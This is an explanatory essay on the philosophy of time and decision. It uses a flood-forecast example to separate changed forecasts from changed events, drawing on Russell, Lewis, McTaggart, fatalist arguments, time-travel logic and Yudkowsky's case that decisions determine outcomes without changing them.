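# Changes in beliefs about the future and changes in the future itself

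## What people mean when they say the future has changed

People say that the future has changed when a forecast changes, when somebody abandons a plan, when a danger passes because somebody acted, or when they think that future events themselves have changed. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Philosophers of time ask whether a future event can first be one way and then another. Theorists of belief and decision ask how a person should think about events that she does not yet know about and may influence. These two questions are easy to confuse, as a flood forecast shows.

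### A flood forecast

A forecaster works in a river town below a dam. On Monday, after a wet weekend, she thinks a flood is possible on Saturday. The dam's engineers plan to keep the gates shut until the following week to save water for the summer. On Tuesday she reads an upstream gauge, sees that the river is high, and thinks a flood is more likely. The river had been that high since Sunday night, but she hadn't checked. On Wednesday the engineers drop their plan and open the gates, gradually lowering the reservoir to make room for the water still on its way. She now thinks a flood is unlikely, and on Saturday the town does not flood.

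By Wednesday evening her neighbours might well say that the future has changed. They could mean any of four things:

- The forecaster's belief about Saturday has changed.
- A plan has changed. The engineers meant to keep the gates shut, and now they don't.
- The river has changed, both in its condition and in what it tends towards. With the gates shut it was heading for the town's streets, and with room in the reservoir it no longer is.
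- Saturday has changed. The water in the town on that day was going to be over the banks, as a matter of fact, and now the fact is a different one.

On Tuesday, only the forecaster's belief changed. The engineers had not changed their plan, the river was as high as it had been on Monday, and what was going to happen on Saturday was still the same. If the forecaster had read the gauge on Sunday night, she would already have believed on Monday what she came to believe on Tuesday.

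On Wednesday, by contrast, the engineers changed their minds, the gates moved, water left the reservoir, and the forecaster changed her belief when she heard about it. The earlier steps could have happened without the later ones. If the gate motors had jammed, the river would have stayed the same despite the new plan, and even after the river changed, the forecaster would have kept her old belief if nobody had told her.

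Saturday did not change from flooded to dry on either day. That would have required a flooded Saturday to begin with, but Saturday happened only once, and it was dry. The belief on Monday allowed for a flood, and there was enough water upstream to cause one, but both of these are facts about Monday.

### Dated events, credences and maps

Part of the trouble is that a phrase like "the river" covers many moments. The river changes between Sunday and the following Friday because the same river is in a different state on each day. A dated event is narrower because it is only what happens at one stated time, such as the state of the river at noon on Saturday.

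Philosophers draw a similar distinction between kinds of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time* gives the example that Sullivan is eating a burrito, which stops being true when she finishes her lunch. The claim that she eats a burrito at 3pm on July 20th 2019 includes the time, so if it is true, it is always true. "The river is high" is a claim of the first kind, and "The river is over its banks at noon on Saturday", with the date filled in, is one of the second. Some philosophers, however, hold that a claim about a future event that could go either way is neither true nor false until the time comes. On their view, the claim about Saturday gains a truth value but does not change from true to false.

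Beliefs vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a speaker who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident of staying alive until his next conference presentation, and is less confident that the presentation will go well. Philosophers call these strengths credences and write them as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A forecast is a credence that somebody states in advance about a dated event, so it involves two dates, the day it is made and the day it is about. If someone forecasts Saturday's weather on Monday and again on Tuesday, those are two opinions about the same day. Someone who then says "Saturday looked possible and now looks bad" is describing a change of opinion, though it is easy to hear the remark as meaning that Saturday itself has changed.

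This contrast is usually described as one between the map, a representation of the world, and the territory, the world it represents. The terms come from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-born engineer and theorist of language, who told American mathematicians in a December 1931 lecture that "a map is not the territory." In that lecture and in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933), he imagined a map that places Paris between Dresden and Warsaw. A traveller who relied on it would go astray, because the real order from west to east is Paris, Dresden, Warsaw.

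Korzybski's slogan that the map is not the territory was only part of his claim. He also held that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to that of its territory. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), an essay by a scholar of maps, sets out both passages and traces what later writers did to them. Korzybski's populariser S. I. Hayakawa dropped the point about structure in 1939, and most people now know only the slogan. The essay also harshly criticises Korzybski for using "map" sometimes for a whole language and sometimes for a single text. Both of his points apply to forecasts. A forecaster's opinion about the river on Saturday is different from the river itself, but it is useful so far as the relations in it match those in the river, such as more water upstream going with a higher level in the town.

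People who say the future has changed may mean that their beliefs about it have changed or that the future itself has. A change in beliefs is like correcting Korzybski's map, which misplaces Dresden, because the correction does not move the city. A change in the future is like building a new road, which changes the country, and then adding it to the map.

### The flood that would have happened

After Saturday, the engineers can fairly say that they prevented a flood. They mean that the town would have flooded if the gates had stayed shut. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were otherwise. No flood took place, and none already existed in the future for the engineers to remove.

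Such statements differ from ordinary "if" statements. *Counterfactuals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. Similarly, a visitor who sees dry streets on Saturday, and doesn't know what the engineers did, can correctly say that if the gates stayed shut, the town escaped anyway. It does not follow that if the gates had stayed shut, the town would have escaped anyway, so the dry streets are no argument against the engineers. Nobody can observe what would have happened with the gates shut, so the engineers have to rely on a model of the river and on what high water did in other years.

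Counterfactuals also help define causes and tendencies. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and a window shatters while Billy ties his shoes. Suzy's throw broke the window and Billy's shoelaces didn't, and a natural explanation is that the window would have stayed whole without the throw. Philosophers now generally agree that this simple account of causation needs repair, though even its critics accept that they must explain the close link between causes and counterfactuals. Similarly, a wine glass has a tendency to break because it would break if somebody dropped it, and it has that tendency even while it sits safely on a shelf. On Tuesday the river had a tendency of this sort, because it would flood the town on Saturday if the gates stayed shut and nothing else intervened. That was a fact about the river on Tuesday, whatever the forecaster believed. The engineers ended the danger by opening the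 gates, although there was no flood for them to act on.

### Determinism and the reality of the future

Determinism, the doctrine that everything is settled in advance, is a different and stronger claim than "Saturday was only ever going to be one way," though the two can sound alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines the world as deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes how things go from then on. "The way things are" must include the state of the whole world. Suppose a woman stays outside tonight because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month ago did not fix that she would, because the star's light entered the solar system only about a day ago. Similarly, the state of the valley on Monday does not by itself fix Saturday's water, since a storm can come in over the hills.

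People tend to associate determinism with two other ideas, fatalism and predictability. Fatalism is the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. In a deterministic world, the town stays dry on Saturday because the engineers open the gates on Wednesday, whereas a town fated to stay dry would do so even if they left the gates shut. As for predictability, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature at one instant and could compute all the rest, "the future as well as the past". No finite being inside the world could do that, and in chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow large, even a forecast for one small region may be impossible. So the forecaster's uncertainty would be just as reasonable in a deterministic world.

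The answer to the question about Saturday does not depend on whether determinism is true. Suppose the engineers had decided by tossing a coin, and nothing before the toss determined how it would land. Then on Monday nothing would yet have determined whether Saturday would be wet or dry, but there would still be only one Saturday, with one water level at noon.

Philosophers also disagree about whether Saturday exists in any sense on Monday. On the block universe view, past, present and future events are all equally real parts of one four-dimensional whole, so Saturday's river is as real as Monday's. Presentists hold that only present things exist, so for them a full list of what exists would include the Taj Mahal but not Socrates or any future outpost on Mars. On the growing block view, the past and present are real but the future is not, and reality grows as time passes.

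According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually think presentism, and perhaps the growing block theory, fits common sense better. But if only the present is real, there has to be a single "now" across the whole universe, and special relativity doesn't include one. Presentists also have to explain what would make it true that there will be outposts on Mars, when no such outposts exist.

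The choice between these views matters less to the flood example than one might expect, because none of them implies that Saturday itself changed. The block contains one Saturday, and it is dry. If presentism is right, Saturday does not exist on Monday, so it cannot be wet then and dry out later. On the growing block view, Saturday is already dry when it comes into existence. Anyone who wants to say that Saturday itself changed must also claim that "the town will flood on Saturday" was true on Monday and had become false by Wednesday night. Presentists can make this claim more easily than believers in the block, because they commonly let a claim be true at one time and false at another. But presentism does not imply it, so they would need a separate argument for it.

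### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rational choice, put the distinction in its present form. His essay *Timeless Control* (2008) addresses how anyone can control a future that physics determines. It argues that people determine what happens but do not change it, because a moment could change only if there were a second time dimension for it to change in. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), a paper about choices that somebody else may already have predicted, explains why it is so tempting to speak of changing the future.

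He describes people who look at the course of their lives and conclude that they will never get tenure, or never save the world. They set to work, and after a while they expect to save the world after all, so it may seem that they have changed the future. He answers that their prediction has changed, and because the prediction is about the future, it feels as though the future has changed too. He calls this "mixing up the map with the territory".

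The thesis is that a dated event only ever has one outcome. People's predictions change from day to day, as do the conditions they base them on. When people speak of changing the future, they attribute those changes to the event itself. This comes naturally to people who picture themselves as acting on the world from outside, though they are part of it.

The argument makes one claim about events and another about psychology, and either could be true without the other. Yudkowsky presents the psychological claim as his own impression, without experimental evidence. It fits the Tuesday example very well, but the people who set to work on their careers are closer to the Wednesday example. Their effort changed their situation as well as their expectations, so if they say that something in the world has changed, they are right. Yudkowsky allows for this with the notion of a future-in-isolation,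 which is what would happen to a part of the world if nothing outside that part acted on it. The mistake is therefore narrower than the phrase about maps suggests. People make it when they infer from their changed prospects that Saturday itself has changed.

It is also unclear how many people take that step. A commenter on *Timeless Control* objected that when we talk about the future changing, we only mean a change in what is likely to happen, in a future that does not exist yet. That seems to be what the neighbours mean on Wednesday evening, and if so, they have made no mistake. But "likely" can refer to the forecaster's opinion or to the river's condition, and on Tuesday only her opinion changed.

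## Why an event at a given time cannot change

Saturday itself could not have gone from flooded to dry, because of what it takes for anything to change. This has little to do with physics or free will.

### Change as a difference between times

In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Bertrand Russell defined change by comparing the same thing at two times. A thing changes if a claim about it is true for one time and the same claim is false for another. For example, if "The dam's gates are shut on Tuesday" is true and "The dam's gates are shut on Thursday" is false, the gates changed.

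Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an egg that is whole at 7:00 and broken at 8:00. He writes it as two variables, which in slightly simplified notation are:

- EGG(t = 7) = whole
- EGG(t = 8) = broken

Neither variable ever takes a second value. People say that the egg changed because they treat the two variables as the same egg, which he describes as a judgment of identity. He thinks this kind of grouping also explains how inflation and employment can seem to cause each other. An economist who writes that employment and inflation in 2005 affected each other has grouped a year of separate hirings and price rises under two names. Once she divides the year into short enough periods, each event affects only later ones, so the causation is no longer circular.

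Yudkowsky's other example is a lamp. It is off at 7:00, somebody flips the switch at 7:01, and it is fully bright at 7:02, so the lamp has changed. But in *Timeless Control* he asks whether anyone has ever looked at a lamp at exactly 7:02, found it off, then looked again at exactly 7:02 and found it on. Nobody has, because any later look shows the lamp at a later time, such as 7:03. The lamp at 7:02 cannot change under Russell's definition, because that definition compares a thing at two different times.

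David Lewis reached the same view in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), which defends the consistency of time travel stories. He describes lasting things as wholes composed of stages at different times. A thing changes when its stages differ, much as scenery "changes" from east to west when one end of the landscape differs from the other. Numbers and the events of a single moment have no stages, so they cannot change. A whole day does have stages. The river may be higher at breakfast on Saturday than at supper, but that is a change within Saturday and does not replace that Saturday with a different one.

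Lewis also describes what philosophers call "Cambridge change", which is easy to mistake for real change. A number can stop being the exchange rate between pounds and dollars. A momentary event that happened exactly a year ago will be a year and a day in the past tomorrow, and people who had forgotten it may remember it. Neither the number nor the event really changes. When the forecaster read her gauge on Tuesday, Saturday went from a day that worried her a little to a day that worried her a lot, but the real change was in her.

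Russell's definition may seem to settle the matter by stipulation, and J. M. E. McTaggart, a Cambridge contemporary, thought it missed what change is. He objected that if a poker is hot on a certain Monday and cold afterwards, then it is always true that the poker is hot on that Monday and always true that it is cold later, so neither fact changes. McTaggart held that real change requires events themselves to change, by going from future to present to past.

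McTaggart held that an event can change only by moving from the future to the present and then into the past. In his example, the death of Queen Anne was once in the future and is now in the past, but it was always her death and always had the same causes and effects. So even on McTaggart's account, Saturday can draw nearer and then recede, but it cannot change from flooded to dry.

### The meta-time regress

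Suppose somebody insists that a moment can change all the same. Yudkowsky's reply in *Timeless Control* comes down to four steps:

1. To change, a thing has to be one way at one time and another way at another time.
2. The lamp at 7:02 has only one time. For it to change, there would have to be a second time dimension, or meta-time. The lamp could then be off at 7:02 at 3:00 meta-time, and on at 7:02 at 3:01 meta-time.
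3. The lamp at 7:02 at 3:00 meta-time also has only one state. For that to change, there would have to be a third time dimension.
4. The same holds at every further level, so however many dimensions there are, some moments cannot change.

He argues against the idea that people control an outcome only if they change the very moment at which it happens. If control required that at every level, no number of time dimensions would be enough, and nobody would control anything. He concludes that control must be something else.

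J. J. C. Smart had used a similar regress in "The River of Time" (1949) against the idea that time flows. A river's speed is the distance it covers in a given time. If time flows, it must also have a speed, which has to be measured against a second time. If the second time flows too, it needs a third. Some defenders of flow reply that time passes at one second per second and needs no other measure. Someone who thinks Saturday can change cannot make a similar reply, because measuring time against itself at least gives a number, while comparing noon on Saturday with itself gives no difference.

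Yudkowsky's regress is a weaker objection to someone who accepts just two dimensions of time. The egg changes even though the egg at 7:00 does not. In the same way, the lamp at 7:02 could change across meta-time even though the lamp at 7:02, as it is at 3:00 meta-time, does not. A person needs a third dimension only if they think moments of meta-time must also be changeable.

One reason to think so would be that meta-time is a kind of time and so must share the nature of ordinary time. In *Time, and Time Again*, Baron and Lin (2022) examine several arguments for this claim and reject them all. They give a preliminary defence of the opposite view, that time might really pass while meta-time does not, or the reverse. The regress therefore defeats the idea that control means changing moments at every level, but it does not show that meta-time is impossible.

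### Stopping at a second time

Philosophers who write about time travel usually call meta-time "hypertime", and several of them add only one extra time dimension. The paper *The Logic of Past-Alteration* lists Jack Meiland (1974), G. C. Goddu (2003), Peter van Inwagen (2010), and Hud Hudson and Ryan Wasserman (2010) among those who use one to make sense of changing the past.

*The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Wasserman 2026), a review of Lewis's paper fifty years on, illustrates two-dimensional time with Marty, the hero of *Back to the Future*, who leaves 1985 in a time machine and arrives in 1955 a moment later. If time is a plane, his departure and arrival can be a moment apart along one dimension and thirty years apart along the other. It is hard to see how they could be both if time is a line. A plane also has room for several histories side by side.

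Suppose the engineers had kept the gates shut and the town had flooded on Saturday. On Sunday one of them takes a time machine back to Wednesday and opens the gates. On a meta-time model, Saturday is flooded at an earlier meta-time and dry at a later one. A historian who writes after the trip will correctly record a dry Saturday, even though Saturday used to be flooded.

Van Inwagen's "Changing the Past" combines meta-time with a growing block. When the engineer arrives on Wednesday, everything in the block after that point ceases to exist, and the block grows again from there with the gates open.

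Either version describes a change in Saturday only if the same Saturday is first flooded and later dry. Saturday then changes just as the egg does. If there are two Saturdays, one history has replaced another and neither day has changed. Nicholas J. J. Smith, a critic of these models, says that the traveller only avoids the old past. He asks what makes a year at one meta-time the same year as a year at another, and he does not allow defenders to just stipulate that they are the same.

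Defenders can reply that philosophers' existing accounts of how an egg lasts from 7:00 to 8:00 also explain how Saturday lasts from one meta-time to the next. But part of what makes it the same egg is that the broken shell came from the whole one. The dry Saturday came from the Wednesday before it, when somebody opened the gates, and the flooded Saturday seems to have played no part in causing it. A defender can say that Wednesday's events and the flooded Saturday both caused the dry one, or that the flooded Saturday settled details that ordinary causes left to chance. Neither is impossible, but the only reason to believe in such a link seems to be that the model doesn't work without it.

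Lewis also did not call two-dimensional time impossible, but he doubted that it allowed the time travel found in stories. A traveller who returns to his childhood expects to find his playmates there, but on a plane of time he reaches a different place, still separated from them along one of the two dimensions. Baron (2017), in *Back to the unchanging past*, goes further and argues that a second time dimension does not provide a model of changing the past, and that adding more does not help. An essay in the online magazine Berfrois uses the name "second time around fallacy" for the idea that a time could be one way at first and another way later. The essay argues that erasing events and replacing them would not change the past, even with a second time dimension.

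These verdicts seem too strong if a defender can explain what makes it the same Saturday. Even then, the engineer may not get what he wanted. After his trip, it is still true that the town was flooded at the earlier meta-time and that people lost their homes. If he wanted the flood never to have happened at any time or meta-time, he has failed, because there had to be a flooded Saturday for him to change.

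The models are also of little use to the neighbours in understanding what happened on the actual Wednesday, when the engineers opened the gates without a time machine. In van Inwagen's growing block model, Saturday did not yet exist on that Wednesday, so no one could alter it. Peter Geach and Patrick Todd do think that the future can change, but they base their arguments on what it means to prevent something rather than on a second time dimension.

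### Changing the past without a second time

Loss argues in *How to Change the Past in One-Dimensional Time* that there is an intuitive sense in which time travellers could change the past without a second time dimension. *The Logic of Past-Alteration* tries to show how this could work. The paper grants that a time traveller could cause events in the past, and that there are possible worlds in which she acts differently from how she actually did. It is harder to say whether she could make the past different from how it used to be.

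Its main example also comes from *Back to the Future*. At 1:22 a.m. on 26 October 1985, Marty's friend Doc Brown has just been shot dead. Marty is about to travel to 1955 and save Doc's life with a warning, after which it will be true that Doc did not die that night. This conflicts with the principle, which most people would take for granted, that whatever is the case will always have been the case.

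In standard tense logic, the formal study of "was" and "will be", this principle is a theorem. "It was the case that Doc is dead" is true at a time if he is dead at some time that precedes it, and "It will be the case that Doc is dead" is true if he is dead at some time that succeeds it. Standard logic assumes that one time precedes another exactly when the second succeeds the first. So if Doc is dead at time A, and time B succeeds A, then A precedes B, and at B it is true that he was dead.

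The paper instead treats preceding and succeeding as two separate relations, so time B, after Marty's trip, can succeed time A without A preceding B. At A, it is true that Marty will reach B, but B's past does not include Doc's death. It includes a different 1955 and a warning to Doc. The two pasts are separate branches that both lead to B. The paper shows that a story like this need not be contradictory, and concludes that changing the past is possible if and only if time could have such a structure.

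The paper treats "succeeds" and "precedes" as technical labels, even though the words ordinarily mean opposite things, and leaves it to metaphysics whether time could be like that. Every time in the model still has only one state. Doc is dead at A, and nothing Marty does changes that, but after the trip A is no longer part of the past. So if time could have this structure, the past could change in one good sense of the words, but a dated event still could not.

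### Making a difference without changing anything

Yudkowsky says he will have to revise his discussion of change if somebody invents a time machine, because time machines might allow events to cause one another in a circle. Lewis accepts that such circles are possible but still denies that anybody can change a moment.

Lewis imagines Tim, who hates his grandfather. The grandfather died in bed in 1957, but Tim builds a time machine, goes back and lies in wait with a rifle in 1921. According to Lewis, the "original" 1921, in which the grandfather lived, and the "new" 1921, in which Tim may kill him, are the same year. If Tim killed him, the grandfather would be both killed and not killed in 1921. So Tim fails, for some commonplace reason such as a noise that distracts him.

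Lewis thinks that nobody can change a past, present or future event from what it originally was to what it is afterwards. People can change the future from the way it would have been without their action to the way it actually is, but he does not count this as an actual change, because it is not "a difference between two successive actualities". Tim can change 1921 in the same sense just by being there.

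In "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979), Lewis again writes that people who "change the future" do make a difference, but the difference is between what actually happens and what would have happened otherwise. The literal truth, he says, is only that the future depends on what people do now.

The engineers made this kind of difference when they opened the gates. It is natural to say that they "changed what was going to happen", and this misleads only if someone thinks that Saturday first had a flood and then did not.

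### Why "fixed" is misleading too

Although Saturday cannot change, Yudkowsky thinks that calling it "fixed" is as misleading as calling it "changeable". A painting stays the same from noon to one o'clock if it looks the same at both times. Noon on Saturday does not last until one, so it can neither change nor stay the same. Calling it fixed means imagining that it persists through a higher-order time.

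Calling the future "already written" is a similar mistake, because "already" puts the future at some earlier time. If you choose at 7:00 to flip a switch and the lamp is on at 7:02, the lamp is on because of your choice. *Timeless Control* describes a mysterious "Determinator" that people may vaguely imagine, which writes down the choice and the state of the lamp separately at 6:00. In this picture neither entry depends on the other, so it would seem that a different choice would have left the lamp as it was.

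Yudkowsky traces this error to the way people picture the block universe. Students of relativity learn to imagine all events together in one four-dimensional crystal, and they tend to see it as a static painting, in which changing one spot leaves the rest as it was. So when they imagine a different choice at one point in the block, they leave everything later in place and conclude that choices make no difference. By the same reasoning, the Allies would still have won the Second World War if a black hole had swallowed the Solar System in 1933. This way of picturing the block leaves out the physical laws that connect events, including those linking open gates on Wednesday with low water on Saturday.

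Yudkowsky adds that nobody can test a counterfactual, so people should pick whichever rule for imagining them leads to good decisions. Wasserman sets out Lewis's more definite rule. To find out what would have happened if the gates had stayed shut, we look at the possible worlds most like ours in which they do stay shut. In judging likeness, it matters most to avoid large, widespread violations of our laws of nature, then to match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then to avoid even small violations.

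Under this rule, a small violation on Wednesday, such as a few neurons firing differently in an engineer's head, might keep the gates shut. Everything then follows the ordinary laws, and the town floods. Keeping the town dry on Saturday would take a much larger violation, such as a mass of water vanishing from the valley. The rule therefore leads to the same answer the engineers would give, without relying on which answer is useful.

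Lewis's work also suggests that Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls the fixed past and the changeable future "both equally illusions". They are equally mistaken as claims about change, but Lewis argued in the 1979 paper that there is a real difference between past and future. Later events depend on what people do now in a way that earlier events ordinarily do not. If the engineers had kept the gates shut on Wednesday, Saturday would have been wet, but the rain of the previous weekend would have been just as heavy. Somebody who calls the past fixed and the future open may mean only that they differ in this way.

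## Determining an outcome without changing it

Ancient philosophers had a good answer to the argument, made more than two thousand years ago, that acting is pointless if the future cannot change. Applied to the engineers, the argument is that the town will either flood on Saturday or it won't, and nothing they do on Wednesday will turn one outcome into the other, so they have no reason to do anything.

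### The lazy argument

Cicero, in *De Fato*, describes a sick man who is wondering whether to call a doctor. Slightly tidied, the argument against calling one goes:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either it is fated that you will recover or it is fated that you will not.
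4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Greek philosophers called this the lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that it works just as well without the word "fate", starting instead from the claim that "You will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. This second version seems to threaten the engineers, because it assumes only that there is already a truth about Saturday.

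The Stoic Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, so he accepted premise 3. He rejected premises 1 and 2 because some events are fated only in combination with others. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it does not follow that Oedipus will be born whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he won't do it without an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated to call a doctor and to recover as a result, and a town may be fated to have its gates opened and so stay dry.

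Chrysippus thought some things are fixed whatever a person does, such as the day of Socrates's death. So he left open that a particular recovery or flood might also be fixed in this way. But showing that it is would require evidence about the disease or the river, and premise 3 provides none.

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, gives a version of the fatalist argument that was popular in London during the bombing. The siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter. A fatalist tells him that he either will or won't be killed by a bomb. If he will, his precautions will be ineffective, and if he won't, they are superfluous, so either way they are pointless. People even said that a particular bomb did or didn't have their number on it.

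Philosophers who deny that claims about an open future are already true or false can reject the fatalist's first step. Dummett thinks this achieves little, because these philosophers usually add that "You will be killed in this raid" becomes true or false when the time comes. The fatalist can then restart the argument from the claim that the sentence is either going to become true or going to become false.

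A better reply to the fatalist is to reject the step from "you are not going to be killed" to "your precautions are superfluous". Suppose the man reaches the shelter, a bomb destroys his house, and he lives. He was going to survive, but he would have died if he had stayed at home, so the shelter was not superfluous. To show that the shelter was superfluous, the fatalist would have to know what would have happened without it, and he can't infer that from the man's survival.

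Dummett is mainly interested in a matching argument about the past. A father hears that his son's ship sank two hours ago and prays that his son did not drown. Somebody objects that the son either drowned or did not, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett assumes that nobody wants to accept the air-raid argument, and asks why the matching argument about the past should be any better. Richard Taylor, an American philosopher, also thought that past and future were alike in this respect, but he drew the opposite conclusion.

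### Taylor's naval commander

In *Fatalism*, Taylor (1962) imagines a man about to open his morning newspaper. It carries one kind of headline only if there was a naval battle yesterday, and another kind only if there wasn't. The man has no power over which headline he reads, because that would give him power over whether the battle took place.

Taylor then imagines a naval commander about to issue the day's order. One order will ensure a battle tomorrow and the other will ensure that there is none. Most people would say that both orders are within his power, but Taylor argues:

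1. If there will be a battle tomorrow, the commander does not have the power to give the peaceful order, because something essential to his giving it is missing, namely a day without a battle.
2. If there will be no battle, he does not have the power to give the order to fight, for a similar reason.
3. Either there will be a battle or there won't.
4. So one of the two orders is not within his power.

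This fatalism differs from the lazy argument's. The philosopher John Martin Fischer defines fatalism as the view that, as a matter of logic or concepts, people are never free to do anything except what they actually do. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) notes that this does not imply that their actions have no influence on future events. Taylor's commander has a great deal of influence, since his order settles whether the fleets fight. Chrysippus's reply therefore doesn't help the commander, because Taylor never claims that the battle will happen whatever the order is.

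Taylor thinks the only way to avoid the conclusion is to reject premise 3, as some readers believe Aristotle did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Aristotle's puzzle with two people in 1900, one of whom says there will be a sea battle on the first day of 2100 while the other denies it. If one of them must already be right, it can seem that nobody later can affect whether the battle happens. Taylor doesn't find it absurd to say that neither is right yet. But he points out that the passage of time alone would then make statements true or false, whereas he had assumed that time has no effects of its own. People who think the future can change have another way to avoid the conclusion, because they can say that the commander can make a true prediction of battle become false.

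Premises 1 and 2 look more doubtful than premise 3. They depend on Taylor's assumption that nobody can do something if a condition necessary for it is missing "at the same or any other time". This is plausible for conditions that must be met beforehand, such as having learned Russian before reading a page of it. But a day without a battle is a result of the peaceful order, and the commander doesn't need it in order to give the order. Similarly, striking a dry match would ensure a flame, but if I leave the match in its box and there is no flame, it hardly follows that I was unable to strike it.

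Taylor replies that his argument doesn't mention causes, and that whether one event is necessary or sufficient for another doesn't depend on which comes first. That is true, but what a person has the power to do does seem to depend on causes. By Taylor's own account, reading the right headline "ensures" that there was a battle yesterday, but nobody thinks the reader has any control over whether it happened. The commander's order, by contrast, ensures a battle by sending ships to fight.

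Berkovski argues in *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism* that a fatalist who ignores causes must end up denying that there are any. He considers a related argument about a man named Jones, who eats at 18:01. According to this argument, Jones has no choice about eating because it was already true at 17:00 that he would, and he has no choice about what was true at 17:00. But suppose a cake in front of him at 18:00 tempted him to eat. The cake can't affect what was true at 17:00 either, so the same reasoning implies that it had no effect on his eating, and that open gates have no effect on a river.

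A committed fatalist could accept this and say that nothing causes anything. Berkovski replies that this would undermine the argument's first premise. We believe that nobody has a choice about the past because causes don't act backwards in time, and a fatalist who denies causation can't appeal to that reason.

### Putting the agent inside the diagram

Yudkowsky thinks that the worry about pointless action comes from a mistaken picture, which he draws as two causal diagrams. In the first, one arrow runs from "physics" to a person's decision and another runs to it from the person. If physics makes the decision certain, the person seems to have nothing left to contribute. In symbols, where p(X | Y) is the probability of X given Y:

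p(decision | physics) = p(decision | physics, agent)

The second diagram has the same shape, with one arrow running from "the future" to the consequence of a decision and another from the person to that consequence. If the future is already fixed, it determines the consequence, and the person again contributes nothing.

Both diagrams place the person outside what determines the outcome. Yudkowsky corrects this by drawing the person inside physics. The engineers' brains, hands and discussions are then among the physical events that lead to Saturday, so physics also determines whatever the engineers determine. He goes further and says that if physics did not determine an outcome, no human choice could.

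He compares psychology with aerodynamics. Aeronautical engineers can predict how an aeroplane will fly without mentioning atoms, but the aeroplane is made of atoms, and the laws of aerodynamics don't exert an extra force on them. "The air lifted the wing" and "the atoms moved as physics requires" describe the same event. Likewise, if the engineers opened the gates because they feared a flood, their fear did not compete with the physical causes of the gates' opening.

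The equation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is about prediction. Someone who knows how dominoes work and that the first in a row has fallen can be certain that the last will fall. Learning that the middle one has fallen doesn't change the prediction, but the last domino would stay up if the middle one hadn't fallen. Similarly, a complete description of Monday might be enough to predict Saturday with certainty, even though the engineers' decision is one of the steps in between.

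*Timeless Control* makes a similar point about calculation. Yudkowsky argues that the present would still be necessary even if someone could work out the future from the past, because nobody could do the calculation without also computing something exactly like the present. This is too strong as a general claim, since astronomers can predict an eclipse without working through every day before it. But even when they use this shortcut, the Moon still has to travel through those days for the eclipse to happen.

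### A world with a script

Yudkowsky also describes a world in which the lazy argument would be right. An alien Author writes a novel and has living people act it out, while hidden machines keep events to the plot. The Author has decreed that the Second World War will happen on schedule, so if Hitler refuses his part, the machines alter his mind or put dreams of grandeur into some other German's head. People in this world still make decisions, but the large events would be the same even if they decided differently.

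Yudkowsky asks what mechanism would let an already-written future produce its outcome regardless of what people choose. He says that, as far as he knows, our world has no such mechanism. Evidence can partly answer the question, because a world with one would usually look different from ours.

The clearest sign would be results that stayed the same when actions varied. If illnesses took their scripted course regardless of treatment, patients in a randomized trial of an effective medicine would recover at the same rate with or without it. The river town would flood just as often in years when the engineers opened the gates as in similar years when they didn't. There might also be traces of the machines at work, such as water draining from the valley by no route anyone could find, or a politician waking up with ambitions that nothing in his life explained.

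An Author could avoid leaving such evidence by writing a script that people happened to follow anyway, so that the machines stood ready but never acted. No trial could rule this out, though there would also be no reason to believe it. If it were true of the flood, the machines would have drained the valley had the gates stayed shut. The town would have escaped either way, but on the actual Wednesday the engineers' decision would still have saved it.

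### Replacing "change" with "determine"

Yudkowsky proposes that decision theorists say that decisions determine futures, outcomes or consequences, rather than change them. He would still talk about objects changing over time, and about causes and counterfactuals. He wants people to find nothing strange in the idea that a decision determines an outcome that is "already fixed". If someone insists on saying that the future is already written, he answers that "we are ourselves the writers".

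This lets him describe control without any change in a dated event. Control is a relation between two parts of the world, such as the engineers and the river. The river's future-in-isolation changes when the engineers open the gates, so they can control it. This remains true even if the whole valley, engineers included, follows deterministic laws. They could not control a river sealed off from them, because its future-in-isolation would never change. But affecting something is not enough to control it, since nobody says that the ground controls an egg that smashes on it.

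The new word has its own problem, because "determine" can also mean "fix, given the laws of nature". In many deterministic theories the laws work in both directions, so a complete description of Saturday would fix what happened on Wednesday, as well as the reverse. In that sense, Saturday's dry streets determine that the engineers opened the gates. Yudkowsky needs a causal sense, in which the gates determine the state of the streets but not the reverse. The arrows in his diagrams show this causal direction, which the word alone doesn't convey.

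Saying "determine" in this sense, instead of "change", can prevent a misunderstanding. Someone who hears that she can't change Saturday may conclude that she has no influence over it. She is less likely to conclude this if she hears that what she does on Wednesday will determine what Saturday is like. The claim doesn't depend on determinism, since opening the gates would determine the outcome even if the engineers had tossed a coin to decide whether to open them.

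### Credit for past choices

Yudkowsky supports the proposal by asking why philosophers worry so much less about the fixed past than about a fixed future. Someone who ate cereal this morning might have chosen something else, but can't change that choice now. People still say that the choice was theirs, just as they blame a murderer for a killing that nobody can undo.

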